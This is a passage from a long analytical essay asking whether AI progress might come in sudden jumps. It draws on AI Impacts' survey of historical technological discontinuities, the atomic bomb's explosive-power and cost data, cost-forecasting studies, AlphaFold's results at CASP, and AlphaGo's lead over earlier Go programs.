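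The share of papers that are disruptive also doesn't measure how much progress comes from large jumps. If a field publishes 100,000 papers a year and only one is a breakthrough, that paper could still account for most of the year's improvement. Citations can't show whether it did, because they don't measure how many years of ordinary progress an advance was worth.

Citations and keywords are better evidence about how widely a field is searching, one of the points on which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree. The narrowing since 2017 somewhat supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that newcomers mostly join the shared approach. But the chance of finding an unexplored approach depends on the number of groups looking elsewhere, which can rise in a growing field even as their share falls.

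The number of new words an advance introduces can be a poor guide to its importance. AlphaFold earned its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, but it produced a much smaller rise in new nouns than cryo-electron microscopy had. But the number of nouns in active use grew strongly. Lu and colleagues think AlphaFold revived old questions about proteins whose structures nobody had been able to work out.

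## How often have technologies jumped far ahead of their trend?

Christiano's argument relies on large jumps having been rare in past technologies. AI Impacts spent about five years looking for such jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summed up the results for 37 trends, ranging from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. (The tables behind her article list 38.)

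The researchers found 63 events that put some measure at least ten years ahead of its earlier trend:

- Ten were worth more than a century of progress and clearly broke with an established trend.
- Five were worth between ten years and a century and also broke clearly with the trend. They include the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa.
- The other 48 were ahead of the researchers' best guess, but the earlier data were too noisy, short or sparse for the gap to mean much.

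The researchers calculated the old rate of progress as the average between an earlier record, which they chose, and the last record before the jump. For example, the greatest height reached by any man-made object rose from 2,700 metres in 1783 to about 17,000 in 1914, or roughly 110 metres a year. In 1918, shells from the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, reached 42,300 metres. The extra 25,300 metres would have taken about 231 years at the old rate but took only four, so the gun was 227 years ahead of the trend.

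AI Impacts looked for trends with jumps by asking for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offering payment for good ones, and searching online images for graphs with sudden rises. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) contained at least one large, clear jump. Because of how they found the trends, the researchers treat this share as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. They may also have missed some jumps, since they followed many trends for only part of their history.

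Even in these trends, large clear jumps accounted for only 14 percent of total progress on average. In the trends with at least one such jump, the share was 38 percent. This is the most direct evidence on whether progress comes mainly in jumps, and it agrees with Christiano's claim that jumps account for a minority of progress.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | What lay behind the jump |
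|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 8,500 | Egypt's first colossal stone building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A method from land, extended under the sea |
| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A much faster cable |
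| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached | 227 | A wish to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft with enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | 132 | A new theory of bridge design |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | 6,800 | Nuclear fission |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 | Rockets with enough range |
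| YBCO, a ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | A new class of materials |

The number of years by which a technology jumps ahead of its trend depends heavily on how slowly the measure had been changing. Beauvais Cathedral in France was only about two metres taller than the tallest structure then standing, but AI Impacts measured it as 138 years ahead because the record had hardly risen for millennia. AI Impacts didn't count it as a clear break from the trend.

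Three of the ten jumps happened because somebody wanted something unusual. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years. About forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The Paris Gun fired small shells, wore out its barrel quickly and could not reliably hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building. The pyramids could be a similar case, since nobody built anything taller than the tallest of them for nearly 4,000 years. We don't know what Egyptians spent on tall buildings before Djoser, so we can't tell whether his pyramid needed a new technique or mostly greater wealth.

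The cables, the flight and the missile involved a threshold. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years, and aeroplanes were improving much more quickly. But a plane couldn't set the Atlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. For the missile, the threshold almost guaranteed a jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The previous record in the data from AI Impacts, set by an airliner in 1945, was under 300 knots, and even the jet bombers of the 1950s were far slower than the missile.

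Competition didn't prevent these jumps. Shipping companies competed for the title of fastest liner, and several teams were trying to win a newspaper's prize for the first non-stop flight. But anyone who compared the speed and range of planes or rockets with those of older vehicles could have seen the jump coming, which is the kind of warning Christiano expects.

The telegraph fits his view less well. One entrepreneur, Cyrus Field, led all five attempts to lay a transatlantic cable and kept raising money after the failures. The first cable worked for about a month and was so slow that a message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Even so, a small group had overtaken the whole shipping industry at a task people cared about. Telegraph lines were already common on land, though, so the basic idea was well known, and Field was mainly short of money and support.

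New ideas mattered most for the bridge, the bomb and the superconductor. The bridge's designer relied on an unconfirmed theory that long decks could be much thinner than engineers thought. Its main span was about 3,500 feet, compared with 1,850 feet for the previous record. Engineers had been building longer and longer bridges for a century, but records of their research spending aren't detailed enough to compare this field with others.

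Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists understood a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, which gave them a shared reason not to look for it. In 1986 two researchers found it in a ceramic at around 35 kelvin, only 26 years ahead of a rather uneven trend. Others quickly tried similar materials, and within a year the record was 93 kelvin. The earlier neglect supports Yudkowsky's view, but the rush of researchers after the first discovery produced the large jump.

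### Do jumps avoid the measures people care about?

Grace leaves open whether jumps are rarer when more effort goes directly into improving a measure, which is the most relevant question here. AI Impacts didn't collect data on research spending for each trend, but it did sort the measures by how close they came to the purpose of the work. Sixteen were product features, such as the size of a ship, that are useful but aren't the main reason for building the product. These averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. The three measures closest to overall value, such as the real price of books, had none.

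Christiano would predict this if people search hardest for the improvements they value most. But the value of shipping is also harder to measure than a ship, and the researchers may have missed jumps in value because the data were poor.

Some of the most famous inventions didn't produce a clear jump. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin was widely used, and the earlier drug seems to have been nearly as effective, although much nastier to take. The printing press more clearly sped up the growth of book production than caused a sudden jump. The doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

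Jumps and faster growth often came together. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the British Fairey Delta 2 broke the airspeed record in 1956, the record's average growth rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress.

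The dates weakly support the idea that jumps become rarer with scale. Seven of the nine clear jumps since 1900, including the smaller ones, had happened by 1960, and research spending has grown enormously since then. But nine jumps is a very small sample, and several of the trends stop early, such as the airspeed data, which end in 1976. Faster progress also makes a ten-year lead harder to achieve.

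### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the most difficult case for the view that jumps shrink as an industry grows. It appeared during the largest war in history, when governments were spending heavily on weapons. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) suggests that the first version of a technology almost always has very little practical value, but the bomb was an exception because it was useful immediately. Korzekwa hasn't tested the pattern rigorously.

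AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of each. The figure rose from about 0.5 for gunpowder in the ninth century to 1.85 for the best chemical explosive of 1942, doubling roughly every 600 years. For the bomb dropped on Nagasaki it was about 4,500, even with the weight of its casing included. That 2,400-fold gain, just over eleven doublings, would have taken 6,800 years at the old rate. A linear trend gives 3.8 million years instead, so the exact number of years depends heavily on the assumed trend, but the jump was enormous under both.

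Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, gives two reasons why nuclear weapons were such a large jump in explosive power. The weakest nuclear source releases more than a thousand times as much energy as the strongest chemical fuel. A bomb also needs a minimum amount of nuclear material to sustain a chain reaction, so engineers couldn't start with a weak bomb and improve it. By contrast, the first jet cars to beat ordinary racing cars were only slightly faster.

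A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. The United States built one after 1945 with the explosive power of only ten tons of TNT. Another reader answered that this weapon was small but still very powerful for its weight, and asked whether a weak bomb would have been any easier to make in 1945, but nobody in the exchange knew.

The bomb did much less for the cost of an explosion. AI Impacts estimated the price of one ton of TNT's worth of explosive power, in 2014 dollars:

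| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, around 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, around 1920 | $10,400 |
| One more early atomic bomb | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| Planned American weapons, 2013 | $400 |

These numbers are rough. The price of an early bomb comes from an anecdote about an admiral, the prices for chemical explosives leave out the rest of the bomb, and some of the weapons planned in 2013 were probably refurbished old ones. But the numbers fit Christiano's estimate that nuclear weapons needed more time and money before they clearly improved destruction per dollar.

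Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considers why a technology might leap in power but not in value for money. People may search harder for improvements in what they care about most, and armies usually care more about the cost of an explosion than its weight. A problem with this explanation, she notes, is that the cost of delivering an explosion may also have fallen suddenly, since one plane could carry an atomic bomb, while the same explosive power in ordinary bombs required a whole fleet with its crews.

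Another explanation is that people start a project as soon as it becomes worthwhile, so it rarely has time to become a great bargain first. Grace doesn't think this explains the atomic bomb, because a few years earlier even physicists generally thought it was impossible, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall.

Physicists began to take the idea of an atomic bomb seriously in about 1939. The Manhattan Project started in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Estimates of its cost range from $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 dollars, or about $2 billion at the time. American munitions production during the war came to a little over $180 billion, so the project's share was probably nearer 1 percent than the couple of percent Christiano suggested to Yudkowsky.

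The bomb's small share of the munitions budget can support either side. A few inventors couldn't have built it, because even 1 percent of that budget was more than most countries could afford. But one country spent that 1 percent on a new idea and got a 2,400-fold gain in a property that chemists had improved less than fourfold in over a thousand years.

Much of the money seems to have gone toward getting the bomb sooner. About half of the budget was spent on enriching uranium by several methods at once, and later nuclear programmes in other countries were much cheaper. Grace guesses that physics determined the size of the jump, while the war explains much of the spending. In the earlier model of fifty groups, adding more groups brought a large discovery forward without making it smaller, and the wartime spending appears to have had the same effect on the bomb.

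### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

We can't estimate how often an ordinary technology jumps from the trends that AI Impacts chose. In 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate this using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, which presumably wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged each technology himself, mostly from its Wikipedia article. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He considered the discontinuity big in 12 of the 50 technologies, or 24 percent.

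Sempere guessed that about a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, clear jump. That is four technologies in 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded up to 10 percent. Excluding printing, the big jumps came an average of 88 years after 1750 or after work on the technology began, whichever was later. He therefore put the yearly chance of such a jump at about 1 percent for technologies that have one at some point, and 0.1 percent for technologies in general.

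Sempere warned that someone interested in jumps would probably see too many. A researcher from AI Impacts added that some entries, such as robotics, were so broad that they contained many technologies, any of which could have jumped. AI Impacts had studied eight of the 50 technologies, including seven that Sempere thought might have had a big jump, and found large, clear jumps in three.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought 24 percent was a reasonable probability for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but he doubted several of the examples. Petroleum use rose quickly because a better fuel was replacing worse ones, which doesn't show that heating or travel suddenly improved. The modern type of transistor was at first slower and less reliable than the one it replaced. Shah accepted printing as an example, and thought it had jumped partly because so little work had gone into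 improving book production. He said he knew very little about most of these technologies.

He also argued for counting jumps in resources separately from jumps in ideas. Radar improved very quickly during the Second World War, but governments were funding a huge amount of parallel research, so the rapid progress could simply be the result of that effort. The distinction is useful for forecasting because large budgets are often visible in advance, while new ideas usually aren't. Among AI Impacts' ten cases, the *Great Eastern* came mainly from unusual spending and the superconductor mainly from a new idea, while the bomb required both.

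Shah considered a hypothetical in which the United States had secretly spent about $1 trillion on an AI project over five years, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Computing budgets were then growing so fast that even this ten-thousandfold increase would have put the project just under four years ahead of trend. He was answering a reader who thought that a forecasting report by Cotra had mostly assumed, without argument, that no such jump in spending would happen.

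Another critic thought the exercise was little help in judging danger, because a few specialists may watch a number rise steadily for years while everyone else is taken by surprise. The growth of European ships, for example, may have been gradual to the people who built them, but it was sudden to the Aztecs.

### The regularity of falling costs

Studies of costs show much smoother progress. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. The graph of this relationship is called an experience curve. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) tested Wright's rule and five others on 62 technologies by using earlier costs to forecast later ones that were already known. Wright's rule did best, but a version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage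 each year, was almost as good. The two give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially too.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how far such forecasts miss, using 53 technologies. They treated the yearly fall in cost as a steady trend plus random variation. The errors in this model have two sources. Random variation builds up over the years, and the forecaster has only a limited record from which to estimate the trend. If a typical year differs from the trend by s, the typical error of a forecast T years ahead, based on m years of data, is

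s × √(T + T²/m)

Suppose a battery costs $100, its cost has fallen by about 10 percent a year for ten years, and a typical year differs from that by 10 percentage points. The forecast for ten years ahead is $35, and the formula gives a typical error of about 45 percent on a logarithmic scale. The true cost will be between $22 and $55 about two times in three. An error of that size puts the cost about four years ahead of or behind schedule. Farmer and Lafond found that good and bad years tend to come in runs, which makes the errors somewhat larger.

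The same battery would get ten years ahead of trend in a single year only if its cost departed from the trend by more than ten times the usual amount. The model would almost never produce such a year. Since the model described the errors for the 53 technologies well, jumps of that size must have been very rare among them.

But these data are biased towards showing smooth progress. Researchers can only draw a cost curve for a product that has been sold for years, so the data leave out failed inventions, secret weapons and anything that hasn't reached the market. A yearly average for a whole industry also hides a sudden improvement at one firm. Most importantly, each curve usually follows one technology, while many of the largest jumps AI Impacts found happened when one technology overtook another. A cost curve for Atlantic telegraph cables would start with the first cable, so it would leave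 out the jump from sending messages by ship to sending them by cable.

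## What does protein structure prediction show?

A single competition has tested rival methods of predicting protein structure since 1994, so its results show when one method overtook another. DeepMind first entered in 2018 and won. In 2020 it returned with a program that performed far better than any other group's.

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that helps determine what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. Finding the shape takes slower and more expensive experiments, such as growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it. Protein structure prediction is the problem of working out the shape from the order alone.

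### A blind test

The organisers of the competition, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have just worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. Entrants receive each protein's amino acid sequence and have three weeks to return a predicted shape, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a review of DeepMind's method. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experiments. Entrants can't adjust their programs to fit the answers because they don't know them. The organisers also choose difficult proteins, so most targets are harder to predict than a typical newly solved structure.

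Many targets resemble a protein whose shape is already known, which a program can use as a template. The hardest targets, called free modelling targets, have no detectable template.

CASP's main score, GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and measure how far each amino acid is from its true position. The formula, as *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* gives it, is

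GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about two-thirds the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms. If a prediction puts 40 percent of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 60 percent within 2, 80 percent within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores 70.

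Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who builds such programs and competed in 2018, wrote an essay about each of DeepMind's victories. In the second, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he explains roughly what the scores mean. A random prediction gets about 20. A program that finds the broad shape gets about 50, and one that finds it accurately gets about 70. Scores exceed 90 only when the small details are also right.

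### Ahead of which trend?

Accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and difficult proteins remained intractable, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. Some researchers tried to simulate the physics of folding, which worked for a few small proteins but not for larger ones. Others assembled shapes from fragments of known structures, with good results mainly for small proteins. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction—Round VII* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) listed the highlights of the 2006 round, which included better use of templates and automatic programs that were catching up with human experts.

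AlQuraishi's first essay, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), tracks the best average score in free modelling. The score was roughly flat for about ten years before 2012, then rose a little in 2014 and a lot in 2016. In 2018 DeepMind's program, AlphaFold, raised it by about 1.8 times the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016. The second-placed group improved by almost exactly that average gain.

Rounds are two years apart, so AlphaFold made 3.6 years of progress in two years, which put it 1.6 years ahead of the trend. In 2016, the academic groups had improved by about as many points, from a lower starting level, but their advance received little press coverage.

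AlphaFold is much further ahead of the trend if the trend includes the flat decade. Suppose scores didn't rise from 2002 to 2012 and then rose by two average rounds by 2016. Two rounds of progress would have taken 14 years, or seven years each. AlphaFold's 1.8 rounds would equal 12.6 years of progress at that rate, putting it nearly 11 years ahead.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets. It produced the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had been best on about a third. On some proteins AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90, while the next-best program scored about 20, which is no better than chance.

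In 2018, AlQuraishi extended the trend, with AlphaFold included, and projected that the average free-modelling score would reach about 85 in 2022. AlphaFold 2 averaged about 88 over all targets, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, and did somewhat worse on the hardest ones, so it was close to the projected level two years early. This was 3.6 average rounds of progress in a single round if he assumed that AlphaFold's own pace would continue, or about 2.5 if he assumed the average pace since 2012.

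| Program | Years ahead of the 2012–2016 trend | Years ahead of the 2002–2016 trend |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (2018) | 1.6 | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020), measured from AlphaFold | 3 to 5 | 16 to 23 |

These are rough estimates. AlQuraishi warned that his trend rested on only a few rounds and that the difficulty of the targets varies. The recent trend is probably the fairer baseline, because by 2016 the field had found a method that worked and was improving it quickly. On that trend, neither program's gain equals the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

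AlphaFold 2 looks more surprising when compared with what experts expected. In 2018 AlQuraishi thought most targets wouldn't score above 90 until the late 2020s, so AlphaFold 2 reached that level roughly eight years early. When he heard in 2020 that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed the median score was around 80.

### From contacts to a single network

The method that ended the flat decade infers a protein's structure from how the protein evolved. Biologists line up the versions of a protein found in many species. If a mutation at position 20 usually comes with a mutation at position 75, the two amino acids probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one has to fit a change in the other. Early programs used these patterns to list contacts, which are pairs of amino acids within about 8 ångströms of each other, and then looked for a shape that matched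 the list. By 2016 Jinbo Xu's research group was using deep neural networks to make the lists much more accurate.

A contact is either present or absent, so a pair 9 ångströms apart is treated the same as a pair 40 ångströms apart. AlphaFold predicted distances instead, as Senior, Evans and colleagues describe in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*. For each pair, it estimated the probability of each range of distances. DeepMind combined these estimates into a function whose value was lowest for the shape that fitted them best. A simple procedure then adjusted the shape, step by step, to make that value as low as possible.

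This final step was simpler than the one most researchers used. AlQuraishi says researchers were so used to feeding contacts into complicated folding programs that few could see that the programs were unnecessary. DeepMind's team also started with a complicated method. They discovered halfway through the 2018 competition that the simple one was good enough, and switched.

AlphaFold's neural network predicted the distances but not the final shape, so training could improve the shape only indirectly. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 end to end, meaning that a single system goes from the related sequences to the positions of the atoms, and training adjusts all of it to make the final shape more accurate. This also discourages the contradictions that can arise when a program predicts every distance separately and produces a set that no three-dimensional object could have.

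AlphaFold 2 also made better use of the sequences from other species. Earlier programs first reduced them to statistics about pairs of positions, which lost a lot of information. AlphaFold 2 processes the sequences directly, using attention, the Transformer's central technique, which lets a network learn which parts of its input to use at each step. It then feeds its results back in as inputs to refine them.

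Academic groups already had most of these pieces:

| Part of the method | Academic work that came before or at the same time |
|---|---|
| Contacts from related sequences | Several groups, from about 2011 |
| Deep networks that improve the contacts | Xu's group and others, by 2016 |
| Distances instead of contacts | Xu, independently, in 2018 |
| End-to-end training | AlQuraishi's program and another called NEMO, by 2018 |
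| Attention to the raw sequences | Only simpler versions |

In 2018 Xu's group could predict distances but had a rather basic way of turning them into a shape. Yang Zhang's group, which came second, had one of the best folding programs but was still using predicted contacts as its input. The two groups worked separately and largely in secret. AlQuraishi thinks that together they knew enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold, and that without DeepMind the field might have combined their advances by 2020. If he is right, DeepMind brought the 2018 result forward by about one round of the competition. He attributes half of AlphaFold's improvement to a few simple ideas and half to very good engineering.

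It is harder to say the same of AlphaFold 2. The two academic programs with end-to-end training used much less information about related proteins and scored worse than mainstream methods. Christiano would expect a new method to start out like this. But end-to-end training went from uncompetitive to dominant in two years, and even AlQuraishi, who had helped to invent it, didn't expect that.

### How crowded was the field?

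Protein structure prediction looks fairly crowded, judging by the number of entrants. CASP's *14th Community Wide Experiment* reports that nearly 100 groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions in 2020. Hou, Wu and colleagues came third out of 98 predictors in 2018, as they report in *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (2019). The same laboratory came seventh out of 146 in 2020, as Liu, Wu and colleagues report in *Improving protein tertiary structure prediction by deep learning and distance prediction* (2021). The predictor counts in these rankings overstate the number of teams, because a laboratory can enter several programs.

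The field was much smaller in people and money. AlQuraishi estimated in 2018 that dozens of academic groups were working on the problem, probably with researchers in the low hundreds. If there were 200 researchers and each cost $150,000 a year, the field spent about $30 million a year. That total is only illustrative, but Christiano's estimate of $10 billion for AI research spending in 2021 is more than 300 times as large.

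DeepMind's team was smaller still, with about ten researchers in 2018 and eighteen joint first authors in 2020. They trained AlphaFold 2 for several weeks on about 128 of Google's specialised AI chips. AlQuraishi calls this a lot of computing by academic standards, but unsurprising for the problem. He was more puzzled that the finished program needed between 5 and 40 graphics processors for hours or days per protein.

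AlQuraishi says drug companies spent virtually nothing on predicting protein structure, even though most drugs work by attaching to proteins. He thought it absurd that a company with almost no background in molecular science could beat them at it. But he also explains why the work offered little immediate profit. A protein's shape is useful early in drug development, and most of the cost comes much later. Chemists also need to know the shape a protein takes when a drug is attached, often to within less than an ångström, and AlphaFold 2 didn't provide that.

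The academic groups also achieved less than you would expect from their number. Many kept their discoveries secret until the next CASP, which took place every two years, so groups kept rediscovering the same things. In the earlier equation, this duplication would lower λ. Students and junior researchers left after a few years, and hardly any laboratory could afford professional software engineers. DeepMind's staff stayed, shared results continually and worked towards one goal. AlQuraishi thinks this mattered more than DeepMind's other resources, though less than the particular people on the team.

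These gains took remarkably little effort. If DeepMind had ten people working for two years before the 2018 competition, it used 20 person-years, while 200 academics used 400 over the same period. But DeepMind also drew on methods, hardware and expertise that the AI industry had funded. The attention mechanism came from work on language, and the public database of protein structures came from decades of experiments. The 20 person-years cover only the work of bringing these together, and nobody could have done it with anywhere near so little effort in 2005.

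### Too little money or too little foresight?

If the important fact is how little people had spent on protein structure prediction, it fits Christiano's claim that neglected technologies are easier to improve. The field had a few hundred researchers, weak engineering and almost no commercial investment. A company with better engineers and more computers could therefore make improvements that a well-funded field would already have made. The 2018 result fits this reading particularly well, because most of what it used already existed in separate laboratories.

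Yudkowsky took AlphaFold 2 as evidence for his own view. In his commentary on Christiano's essay, he wrote that AlphaFold 2 shocked the field even though the first AlphaFold already had. He thought DeepMind had combined many pieces with scattered precedents, and that only DeepMind knew how to build something so complicated without an earlier example to copy. He also pointed out that AlphaFold 2 had crossed a threshold of usefulness because, unlike the first AlphaFold, it was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape.

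One of his claims is easy to check. He said that a believer in smooth progress would have expected somebody else to have a program 90 percent as good before DeepMind built AlphaFold 2. A review, *Protein Structure Prediction*, compares the programs by a different measure of accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1:

| Targets | AlphaFold 2 | Best other program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.95 | 0.85 | 89% |
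| All | 0.91 | 0.74 | 81% |
| Hardest | 0.84 | 0.61 | 73% |

So nobody else was 90 percent as good, even on the easiest targets, and the gap was widest where the problem was hardest.

Christiano was much less impressed. When Yudkowsky asked whether AlphaFold 2 counted as a prototype that had a large impact straight away, Christiano answered that he had no idea what it was good for or how many people had been working on it. He guessed that its value was pretty small. He is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost, but a tenfold return in one case chosen for its success wouldn't surprise him.

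To apply that standard roughly, suppose AlphaFold 2 took 15 people four years, and each cost $1 million a year including computers. The project would have cost $60 million, so it would have to be worth well over $600 million to surprise Christiano. The work earned a Nobel Prize and biologists use it widely, but its monetary value is difficult to estimate. If that value were high, AlphaFold 2 would be close to the kind of counterexample he described.

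The case also weakens his claim that many people will usually be working on a problem worth a lot of money. AlQuraishi called protein folding a central problem of biochemistry and asked how researchers could have neglected it so badly. Part of the answer may be that the benefits are spread across all of biology and no single company could collect most of them. A problem like this can be very valuable to the world without attracting many researchers.

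Apart from the question of funding, many people predicted progress poorly. The best evidence is AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast, because he already knew that DeepMind had joined the field and what it could do. He had even warned that people were becoming too optimistic, since an entrant like DeepMind arrives only once. He later said that before AlphaFold 2 nobody knew whether a solution was a year, a decade or a century away.

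His mistake shows that an expert can badly misjudge the next two years of his own field, but not that a large industry would have left the same ideas unused. In the fifty-group model, more independent groups find the large improvement sooner, even if researchers have no idea when it will come. Protein prediction resembled the version in which nearly everyone pursues the same approach. Dozens of groups were refining contact predictions and folding programs, while very few were trying to train a whole system end to end. More money might have changed that, but if it had gone to existing groups, they would probably have spent much of it on better contact predictions.

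### After AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's rivals quickly copied its first method. Its researchers explained AlphaFold at the 2018 conference in enough detail for many groups to reproduce it, and trRosetta, an academic program that worked in a similar way, appeared before the next competition. By 2020 other groups had made major improvements of their own, according to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, but they were still far behind AlphaFold 2.

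DeepMind disclosed far less about its method at the 2020 conference, but its second lead didn't last long either. In 2021 David Baker's academic group released RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, and DeepMind published its own method and code. *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine* notes that Meta followed with ESMFold and a database of 617 million predicted structures. In 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. Other groups released comparable open programs, such as Boltz-1 and Chai-1, within the year.

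So rivals needed months to match an advance that AlQuraishi had expected to take the field most of a decade. Knowing that something is possible, and roughly how, makes it much easier to repeat. The public release of AlphaFold 2 also made later leads hard to measure, because other groups could build it into their own entries. A close contest might only mean that everyone was using the same program.

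Progress on single proteins seems to have stopped since 2020, but mostly because scores are already close to the highest achievable. The organisers of CASP concluded that one group's predictions rivalled experiments in accuracy (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction*). In a later paper on the 2024 round, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, they found that the share of proteins predicted to within 1 ångström hadn't increased over the last three competitions. They think predictions are approaching the accuracy of experiments. AlQuraishi puts the limit at a score of about 95, which leaves less than three points to gain from the median of 92.4, however many people work on the problem.

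A slowdown is easier to look for in problems that still have room for improvement. One is predicting the structures of complexes, which many proteins form in order to work. These predictions improved suddenly once AlphaFold 2 was available. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* says that the 2022 competition confirmed the improvement for many complexes, but that pairs of antibodies and their targets remained difficult. Running a program many more times helped in some of those cases, but this required extra computing.

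Predicting RNA structures and drug binding is a different case, because researchers have much less data to train on. AlQuraishi estimated in 2020 that there were about a tenth as many known structures of complexes as of single proteins. The data on drug molecules are scattered and often belong to companies, and the molecules are more varied than proteins. There are also far fewer known RNA structures. The measures of success are also changing. In *Functional relevance of CASP16 nucleic acid predictions as evaluated by structure providers*, Kretsch, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) had the scientists who supplied the RNA and DNA structures for the 2024 competition judge the predictions by their relevance to function.

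If progress on these problems is slow, the cause may be a shortage of experiments, which adding more AI researchers won't fix. AlQuraishi thought predicting complexes would be easier than reaching AlphaFold 2 had been, but he said the field as a whole had solved 90 percent of the problem with 10 percent of the effort. By that estimate, the remaining 10 percent will take nine times as much work as the first 90 percent.

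He also worried that a fast victory would keep many laboratories from publishing ideas that might have been useful elsewhere, because it is difficult to publish a different method once one has solved the problem. Consistent with this worry, Lu and colleagues report the same cycle of exhaustion in structural biology after AlphaFold as in computer science.

### What carries over to AI?

AlphaFold 2 shows that a large leap can still be possible on a scientific problem with a public scoreboard, around a hundred entrants and decades of work behind it. The number of people who call a problem important is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly anyone has searched for a solution. A better guide is the number of well-funded groups trying different methods, and protein structure prediction had very few.

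The main lines of AI research have far more money and people than protein prediction did, so the case is weak evidence that a newcomer could overtake them in the same way. It is better evidence about the many smaller problems to which people might apply AI. A field with a few hundred academics, a clear measure of success and plenty of data could still see several years of progress at once when a large laboratory starts working on it. DeepMind's victory at the board game Go, which Astral Codex Ten lists beside AlphaFold among Yudkowsky's favourite examples, may be another such case.

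DeepMind also borrowed from a much larger field. It brought neural networks, chips and engineers that the AI industry had developed for other purposes into a discipline that had hardly begun to use them. AI research has no neighbouring field of that size with better tools to borrow. A leap there would more likely have to come from an idea that AI researchers already have but are neglecting, or from one that nobody has had yet.

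## What do game-playing programs show?

Before DeepMind turned to proteins, it had already overtaken another older field. In 2015 its program AlphaGo beat all its rivals at the board game Go, which had attracted much less work than chess. Games are useful for comparing fields because the effort behind them varies widely and match results measure skill precisely. The usual measure is the Elo rating, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives their expected score against each other. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games, and a lead of 400 means winning about 91 percent.

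### How far ahead was AlphaGo?

The strongest earlier Go programs judged a position by playing out many quick, partly random games from it and counting the wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which added two neural networks to this method, one to suggest promising moves and one to estimate who was winning. On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs.

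Christiano and colleagues discussed the size of this jump in September 2021. Christiano estimated it as follows:

1. Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year.
2. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at the old rate.
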